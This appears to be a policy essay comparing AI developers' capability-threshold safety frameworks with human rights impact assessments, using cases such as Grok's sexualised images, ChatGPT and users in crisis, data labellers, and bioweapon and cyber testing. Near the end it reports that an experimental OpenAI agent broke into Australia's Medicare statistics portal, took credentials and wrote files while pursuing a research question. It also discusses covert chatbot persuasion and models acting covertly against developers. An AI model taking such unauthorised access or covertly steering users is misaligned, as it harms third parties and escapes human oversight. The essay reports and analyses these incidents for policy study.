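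The research threshold shows how much room for judgement a threshold can leave. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Because this progress compounds, if models normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

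In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means improving 76-fold in a year and a factor of two means 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure in AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

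Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner explains that there is a good reason to allow this, since the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. But Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts, so readers cannot check the expectation.

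The outside review was worth having because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. But METR worked on Anthropic's terms, since Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose that there were redactions. Few developers allow even this much outside review.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes made the policy stricter, such as the April 2026 revision that gave the Trust a veto over who reviews the company's risk reports. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. The report followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and early signs that a model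 called Astra was close to the top cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI was therefore rewriting its rules when they mattered most, and it does not appear to have published the new version yet.

The most disputed revision is Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise on 24 February 2026.

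Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic has promised only that it "would strongly consider" a pause in such a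 race.

The company's argument is serious because a pause by one developer might achieve little. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could lead the companies to weaken their standards together. GovAI also worries about how other developers will respond, though it sees a case for a company being honest about the limits on what it can promise. A promise that Anthropic expected to break would have been worse than none. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the organisers cited the February change among their reasons.

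Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, to protect its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. No security incident had forced the decision, and he called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

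*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not suggest that investors punish a short delay. An open-ended pause would test investors much more. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own models, as an experiment it is free to end.

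## Harms that rights assessments catch and capability thresholds miss

Developers wrote their capability-threshold frameworks for rare catastrophes, so omitting everyday harms is not a serious flaw in them, but some of those harms affect enormous numbers of people. A human rights assessment is better suited to finding these harms, at least in principle. It is much easier to argue after a disaster that an assessment would have caught it than to find a case where one did, so the two claims need separate evidence.

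### Sexual images made with Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results where anyone could see them. The requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, put Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images in nine days. That was 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

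Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in part of the output, and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample, and The Decoder reported the results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics published its own sample in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

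| | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, including 101 images of children | 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women | None |

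The totals differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. AI Forensics' percentages imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the Times's 41%, so the figure of 1.8 million seems fairly reliable for women. The figure for children is less reliable because it comes from 101 images, each representing about 231 in the total. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about who was under 18.

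Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or try to establish consent. Some of the images may have shown invented people, or users who wanted pictures of themselves. But The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. If only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

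### What xAI's framework covered

xAI (2025) had updated its risk framework on 30 December, the day before the surge. The framework deals with two kinds of risk: malicious use, by which xAI mainly means weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control of an AI system. It does not mention sexual images.

xAI focused on "catastrophic risk" as California law defines it. A catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Non-consensual images fall outside this definition however many people they show.

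Under the framework, a model could also be released only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Grok could have met both conditions and still edited any photograph a user supplied to undress the person in it.

xAI wrote that its framework was not limited to catastrophes. Its basic policy was to train its models to refuse requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime and posed a risk of severe harm to others. This could have covered sexual images of children, but xAI set no threshold for them. The company also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because staff could watch public conversations and respond rapidly. In this case the evidence was public on the company's own network, but X did not restrict image generation to paying users until 8 January.

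The number of images then fell sharply. The following week, X said it would stop Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but this did not apply to the Grok app or website, according to Conger and colleagues. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users warned that the subject had not consented, as reported in Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). SpaceXSI is xAI's current name.

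xAI (2026) issued a new framework in June. It has four main risk domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company now includes harm to "fundamental rights" among the possible effects of those risks and lists community consultations among its possible sources of evidence. It still has no domain for intimate images, five months after the scandal. Stelling and colleagues criticised the frameworks in general for lacking a process to detect emerging threats, but by June this threat had long since emerged.

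### What a rights assessment would have asked about Grok

BSR listed sexual images made without consent among its 18 risks in February 2025, ten months before the surge. An assessor could have spent an afternoon turning BSR's worked example into three questions for xAI: whether anyone had tested if determined users could get around Grok's safety training, whether Grok filtered requests for such images, and whether victims could report them.

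The harm would also have ranked high on severity because it humiliates people, can affect anyone with a photograph online, and is hard to undo. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after a post was removed, anyone with the direct link could still open the image.

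In BSR's example, the companies in the value chain can blame each other. Here one corporate group trained the model, built the product and ran the network that published the results, so it could blame only the users, as it has done in court. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing over images, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". The company removed the video for breaking its terms. According to Claims Journal, the company argues that it did not determine what users asked for, and that the remaining images cannot breach Asato's privacy because sensible viewers would recognise them as fictitious.

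The High Court has not yet decided whether that defence works in English law. It would be weak under the UN Guiding Principles, because a company contributes to a harm if it makes the harm easier and should have known about it, whatever the users intended. The point about fictitious images depends on the harm being the deception of the viewer, but a woman can suffer from such a picture even if everybody knows it is fake.

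### The assessment that X did carry out

It is unclear whether xAI ever commissioned a human rights impact assessment of Grok. But the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess risks to fundamental rights, and X had produced three annual reports. None of them assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as "managed".

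This weakens the claim that rights assessments would have prevented the scandal. X had a legal duty to carry out something close to a rights assessment and did so three times, but it missed the harm because it left Grok out. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in the reports. The European Commission has not yet ruled on that. The problem was less the method than X's failure to apply it to Grok. But a company that chooses what to assess can always leave out a harmful product, and it has an incentive to do so.

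The women in the pictures, along with researchers, journalists and regulators, caught the harm only after it had begun. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the kind of outside review that could have given a warning, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" on 22 January.

### Users in mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of a crisis. The percentages are tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the percentages in the first two rows below into numbers of users.

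| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 800 million users | Good replies on hard tests, August model | Good replies on hard tests, October model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

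The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the percentages had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning, but OpenAI did not publish new percentages with the new user count.

These estimates could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people a week to the total. The detector also misses people who never say what they are planning.

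A more important limit is that the table counts people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some of the people in distress probably got good advice, and a few may be alive because of it. OpenAI has not published how many got a dangerous reply, and the test scores don't show this either, because the company deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. By February 2026, a California court had gathered mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. These are allegations, and OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment. But the company had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes missed content because they underestimated its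 severity.

### Suicide under OpenAI's criteria and under the UN's

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not track suicide in 2025, although suicide comes closer than most everyday harms to meeting the company's five criteria for tracking a risk. A bad reply could plausibly lead to a death, OpenAI can measure the replies, and death is irreversible.

The harm might even be severe enough to meet OpenAI's definition, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If bad replies led to the death of one in 25,000 of the people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, 48 people would die each week, or about 2,500 a year. This rate is hypothetical, and the real one may be far lower, but a company with this many users cannot assume that the total is small.

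Suicide most clearly fails the "net new" criterion, because people could already find encouragement to kill themselves on internet forums in 2021. The framework also tracks dangerous abilities, but when a chatbot goes along with a suicidal user, the failure is poor judgement, and a more capable model might well respond better.

A rights assessor would start from the rights to life and health, ask which users are most vulnerable, and identify children and people with mental illness. OpenAI describes the worrying conversations as "extremely rare", which is true in percentage terms. But under the UN Guiding Principles, an irreparable harm that threatens so many people should have been near the top of the list of risks to address.

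A *good* rights assessment would have caught the harm, but BSR left it off its list of 18 risks even though it knew of such deaths. It is not established whether OpenAI ever assessed the risk to users' rights.

OpenAI's product safety staff deserve part of the credit for what did happen. They had tested models for replies about suicide and self-harm for some time before October 2025. Then they did a good deal more:

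- In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which apply safety rules more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported.
- It introduced parental controls the same month, which notify parents of possible danger.
- More than 170 clinicians helped it write and grade replies.
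- It added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models.
- In February 2026 it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify.

The test scores suggest that this worked. They also mean that the GPT-5 model on sale in August 2025 handled only 27% of the difficult conversations about psychosis and mania as OpenAI wanted, and that the company could fix most of this within weeks once it tried. The scores should be read with caution because OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. When the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, they found 39–52% fewer bad replies, which is a solid but less dramatic improvement.

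OpenAI later added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Work on a harm that the Preparedness Framework excludes could therefore improve the safeguards for harms it includes.

### Open and covert persuasion

In the 2026 paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found in experiments that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

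*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

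The two approaches would rank these results in opposite orders. A capability threshold is based on how much a model can change people's minds, so by that standard the open conversation is 21 times as worrying. A rights assessor may see little problem with it, because people openly try to persuade each other all the time, and a user who knows what the chatbot is doing can argue back or close the window. The assessor's main concern would be the eight weeks of covert argument, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and the users never learned that anyone was interfering.

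A rights assessor would ask who chose the chatbot's opinions, whether users knew, and whether they could switch it off. The assessor could condemn a product regardless of its ability to persuade, because a company that secretly tries to steer its users' politics wrongs them even if few of them are persuaded. The next version may also be more persuasive.

The frameworks come closer to covering manipulation than the other cases. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and xAI added the subject in June 2026 after leaving it out the previous December. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, 14 months before Hackenburg and colleagues published. A sample policy on METR's website defines the risk as an ability to manipulate people at scale "in ways that cause large-scale harm". What this definition covers depends on what counts as large-scale harm. A one-point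 shift in opinion on one policy would probably not qualify, although it could decide a close referendum.

Measuring capabilities worked quite well for catching the problem. A government institute that tests AI for dangerous capabilities helped produce the first result, though no developer's threshold had required it. On the rights side, Raman and colleagues had tested models for political slant, but only in single headlines, so their method would have missed a chatbot that brings up the same argument for two months. None of these studies shows that a company has covertly persuaded its users in practice.

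### The people who label the data

Suppose a developer trains two identical models on identical data. It paid the people who labelled the data for one model $20 an hour and gave them counselling, but paid those who did the same work for the other $2 an hour with no counselling. No test of the models can reveal this difference, because the harm happened to the workers before the model existed and does not affect its outputs.

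In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, through the outsourcing firm Sama, to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said its workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. The workers who spoke to TIME said the job had left them mentally scarred.

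OpenAI had no capability-threshold framework when it signed the contracts in late 2021, because nobody had yet published one. Later frameworks would not have caught the suffering of workers in Nairobi, because they measure only what a model can do.

The Universal Declaration includes a right to just pay and working conditions, so a rights assessor could have asked how much the workers take home, as opposed to what the supplier receives, and how many disturbing passages they read in a shift. The assessor could also have asked who pays for a psychologist and whether workers can refuse a task without losing their jobs. The answers are easy to get because the supplier knows them and has a contract with the developer.

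Improving the workers' conditions would have been fairly cheap. Another $2 an hour would have at least doubled their pay and added 16% to what OpenAI paid Sama. OpenAI's position was that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. If so, under the UN's rules OpenAI would at first be only directly linked to the harm, but it would probably become a contributor if it knew about the conditions and kept buying Sama's services.

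The workers were labelling these passages to help OpenAI build a filter that would keep such material from ChatGPT's users. A safety team that counted only harm to users would have recorded a clear success. The best argument for looking at the whole value chain is that protecting one group can expose another to the same material.

Again, a journalist exposed the harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI had assessed the workers' rights. BSR knew about data workers' conditions by 2025 but left them off its list of 18 risks, which also omitted suicide.

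### Whether other protections are enough

Defenders of capability thresholds can reasonably argue that existing product safety teams, consumer law and data protection law are the proper tools for dealing with sexual images and bad advice. They can also argue that adding such harms to a framework meant for biological weapons would distract the few people who work on that threat.

The reply is strongest in the case of users in distress. OpenAI's product safety staff tested how the model handled suicide, found that it fell short and improved it, all outside the Preparedness Framework. The courts can now decide whether the company owes anything to the families who sued. But much of the improvement came after at least one death that a family blames on the product, and discovering faults through lawsuits is slow and painful.

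A company may have a product safety team but give it too few people to do the job. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

Authorities acted quickly at first. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The Record reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. This pressure probably contributed to X's restrictions.

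On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. The Act generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private. If the picture is pornographic, the Act does apply, but its rules are about keeping children from seeing it. Data protection law fills some of this gap. The same day, Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering whether they had built in safeguards against such images.

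Nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had made no finding on the images. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also persuaded X to make a worthwhile change outside the investigation's purpose, fixing a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography.

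Legislators evidently thought existing law was not enough. Creating an intimate image of someone without consent became a crime in Britain on 6 February, and the EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the answer when the EU has yet to enforce the old ones against X. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, think the EU needs stronger rules because the current ones apply only after the harm is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. At CCDH's estimated rate of about 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have made about 547,000 more in that time.

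Persuasion falls partly outside these protections. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI that distorts people's behaviour, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that shifts opinion by one point. Data protection law might apply if the chatbot used a profile of the user's politics. Consumer law protects people from misleading sales pitches, but an argument about economic policy is not a sales pitch. OpenAI relies on its terms of service, which would not bind OpenAI if it were covertly persuading users.

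The reply fails completely for data workers. They are not consumers, the problem is not their personal data, and a product safety team looks after users. Labour law can protect them, but workers in poor countries often have trouble enforcing it. Laws that require large companies to check their supply chains can also protect them, but these laws are recent.

The defender's conclusion is still mostly right, even though the premise is not. A threshold would be the wrong tool for at least three of these harms. Testing Grok's ability to edit photographs would have been useless, because ordinary photo editing requires the same ability, and no test of ability can distinguish a model made with exploited labor from one made with fairly paid labor. But the frameworks set a point at which a bad result is supposed to stop a release, which the other protections mostly lack. xAI's rules did not allow it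 to release a model that answered one in 20 of its restricted questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not announce a score that would block a release when it added psychosis and emotional reliance to its standard tests.

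## Harms that capability thresholds catch and rights assessments miss

xAI's limit on restricted biology questions is crude, but BSR sets no minimum standard at all that a model must meet before release. That matters fairly little when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, because the developer can correct it after the first complaints. It matters much more for an engineered epidemic, when the first complaint would come too late.

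### Why rights assessors overlook rare disasters

Rights assessors try to identify and talk to the people a model may hurt. Someone who got a wrong answer about their benefits can explain how it affected them, but assessors can't interview the victims of a future epidemic, who could be anyone and haven't been harmed yet. Assessors also look for settings where mistakes do serious harm, such as courts and hospitals, but somebody planning to make a weapon may use the same chatbot as a biology student.

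Assessors learn much of what they know by studying harms that have already happened. This works well for leaks of personal data, because there have been so many. As far as anyone knows, no one has yet killed thousands of people with a language model's help, so assessors have no such case to study.

Sampling a model's outputs, as Raman and colleagues did with headlines, is also a poor way to find rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous laboratory advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a capability test, the tester asks for the dangerous advice directly and repeatedly.

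Rights assessments usually begin with a product or a customer, as Microsoft's did. By then the developer has trained the model, and its staff may have been using it for months.

None of BSR's 18 entries is specifically about weapons of mass destruction or losing control of an AI system. Within the "bodily integrity" group, an assessor could place a biological weapon under help with attacks on individuals, and an attack on the electricity grid under failures of critical systems. BSR lists cyberattacks alongside fraud under economic, social and cultural rights, although an attack on a hospital's computers can also kill patients.

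### The argument from the right to life

A defender of human rights due diligence can reply that assessors chose these habits and that the UN Guiding Principles do not require them. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration protects everyone's right to life, which covers mass deaths as well as individual ones. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the treaty on civil and political rights wrote that states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can breach the right even if nobody dies. It also found the use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with the right to life. Those duties fall on states, but companies should respect the same right, and the Guiding Principles cover both potential and actual harms.

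The severity rule in the Guiding Principles even favours planning for catastrophe. Suppose a developer knows that a fault in its chatbot will kill 300 people. It also estimates a one in 10,000 chance that the model will help someone start an epidemic that kills two million. The epidemic's expected death toll is 200, so a manager who multiplies severity by likelihood would deal with the fault first. The severity rule puts the epidemic at or near the top of the list, because it would affect far more people and nobody could repair the harm.

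An assessor who followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights closely would have had to consider biological weapons. The main reason assessors have not done so is habit, but the wording of the principles encourages that habit. The commentary to Principle 18 directs companies to consider effects on "specific people" in a specific context. The principle also calls for human rights expertise, which usually means a lawyer or a campaigner, who cannot tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

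The severity rule also gives an assessor no way to separate a plausible catastrophe from a far-fetched one. A model that starts a nuclear war by emailing a general would rank just as high as one that helps make a pathogen. A developer has to run technical tests to find out which of these its model could actually do.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached CB-1 too.

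Anthropic may apply a threshold's safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, so a model treated as having reached it may not have done so. The lower threshold calls for continued and wider protections but not for withholding the model from release, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

The higher threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic found the decision on Mythos 5, an earlier model, much less clear than the decisions on its predecessors. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Most people would consider that dangerous whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

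Anthropic used both automated and human-run tests to see whether the next version, Mythos 5.1, could replace the very specialised experts needed for a new weapon, and concluded that it could not. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, noted that this conclusion depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test it could identify for the threshold dated from May 2026, about three months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

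In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that does well on a virology exam may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that would normally block some of the answers.

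| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row, which was the main measure, is not statistically significant. It comes from four people in one group and five in the other. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required designing DNA.

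The AI group did better on some other measures. It grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that range would mean that AI made success less likely.

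The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only a third as many did. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial does not show how far a beginner would get alone. They warn against using the result to estimate the worst case.

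The participants used mid-2025 models, which are now several generations old. Some were from the Claude Opus 4 series, which Anthropic had put under stronger biological safeguards in May 2025. The trial is therefore some evidence that Anthropic acted before the danger was real, although the range of estimates is wide enough to allow the opposite conclusion. A developer that "catches" a harm of this kind is taking a precaution against something that might never have happened, so nobody can identify a person whom the safeguards saved.

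The UN Guiding Principles do not prevent a rights assessor from commissioning such a trial. The funders of this one included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

### Cyberattacks

Tests of hacking ability have had a more visible effect on who can use a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. The company now releases its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Claude Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity and biology tasks, while Claude Mythos is the same model with different safeguards. For version 5.2, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can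 apply for access to Mythos.

Here, a measured ability clearly led to a restriction, although the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require one. BSR had also suggested screening firms that want access to a model, but it had no test to show which models need such screening.

A rights assessor would still raise concerns about the people Anthropic turns away. A small human rights group under attack from its own government needs a good defensive tool at least as much as a bank does, but has fewer staff to fill in an application.

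The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and kept the rest. The change looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test. But a model that passes four-fifths of a hacking test is still a capable hacker, and a persistent attacker can try again when it fails.

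Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Leaving material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads the weights. Someone with the weights can undo it by training the model further on the missing material, but that takes time and skill. Without the test scores, nobody outside Moonshot could tell how little ability the omission removed.

### Models at work inside the developer

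Developers use their own models for months before the public does, and some models are never released. Suppose a developer runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write code and carry out experiments. The model has no customers to consult, no complaints to read and no product to examine. If the developer schedules its human rights impact assessment for the launch, the assessor will miss all of this internal use.

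Some capability thresholds apply at this stage. Anthropic tests whether its models could automate its own research, and judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. It also rated the model's "alignment risk", which includes the danger that a model will act covertly against its developer, as very low. BSR's list of risks has no equivalent of either judgement.

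OpenAI's framework generally calls for safeguards during development only at the higher of its two capability levels. A model at the lower level, or one that nobody has tested yet, can therefore run inside the company with fewer restrictions than it would have when customers use it.

Here too, the UN Guiding Principles are broader than due diligence in practice. Principle 17 covers harm from a company's own activities, which include training a model. The OECD tells developers to consider misuse by their own staff before release. Even without customers, an internal model with internet access can affect rightsholders because it can reach other people's computers.

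### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model by giving it research questions to answer from public information. The model was an agent, so it could carry out a series of actions on its own. OpenAI did not intend to release it and had not given it the full safeguards of its public products, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria.

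The agent had trouble finding the answer. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance. The site belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme.

OpenAI reported that the agent ran commands there, took aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. It did not access any individual patient's records. OpenAI also found that its models had obtained statistics from three other public bodies and, in some cases, technical information about their systems, but no individual records.

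OpenAI gave a milder account in its original email to Services Australia, writing that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports this from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI may have learned more later, but the agency's staff began their investigation with the wrong information.

Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That seems right for patients, and the information the agent took has since become public. Marles also said that "the system itself has not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, published four days later, of an agent that took credentials and wrote files on the server.

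Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age. The dates when the agency alerted Australia's signals intelligence service and contacted OpenAI come from the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent broke into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, during a review of "billions" of past runs |
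| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and told the signals intelligence service |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details |
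| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach while in New York |
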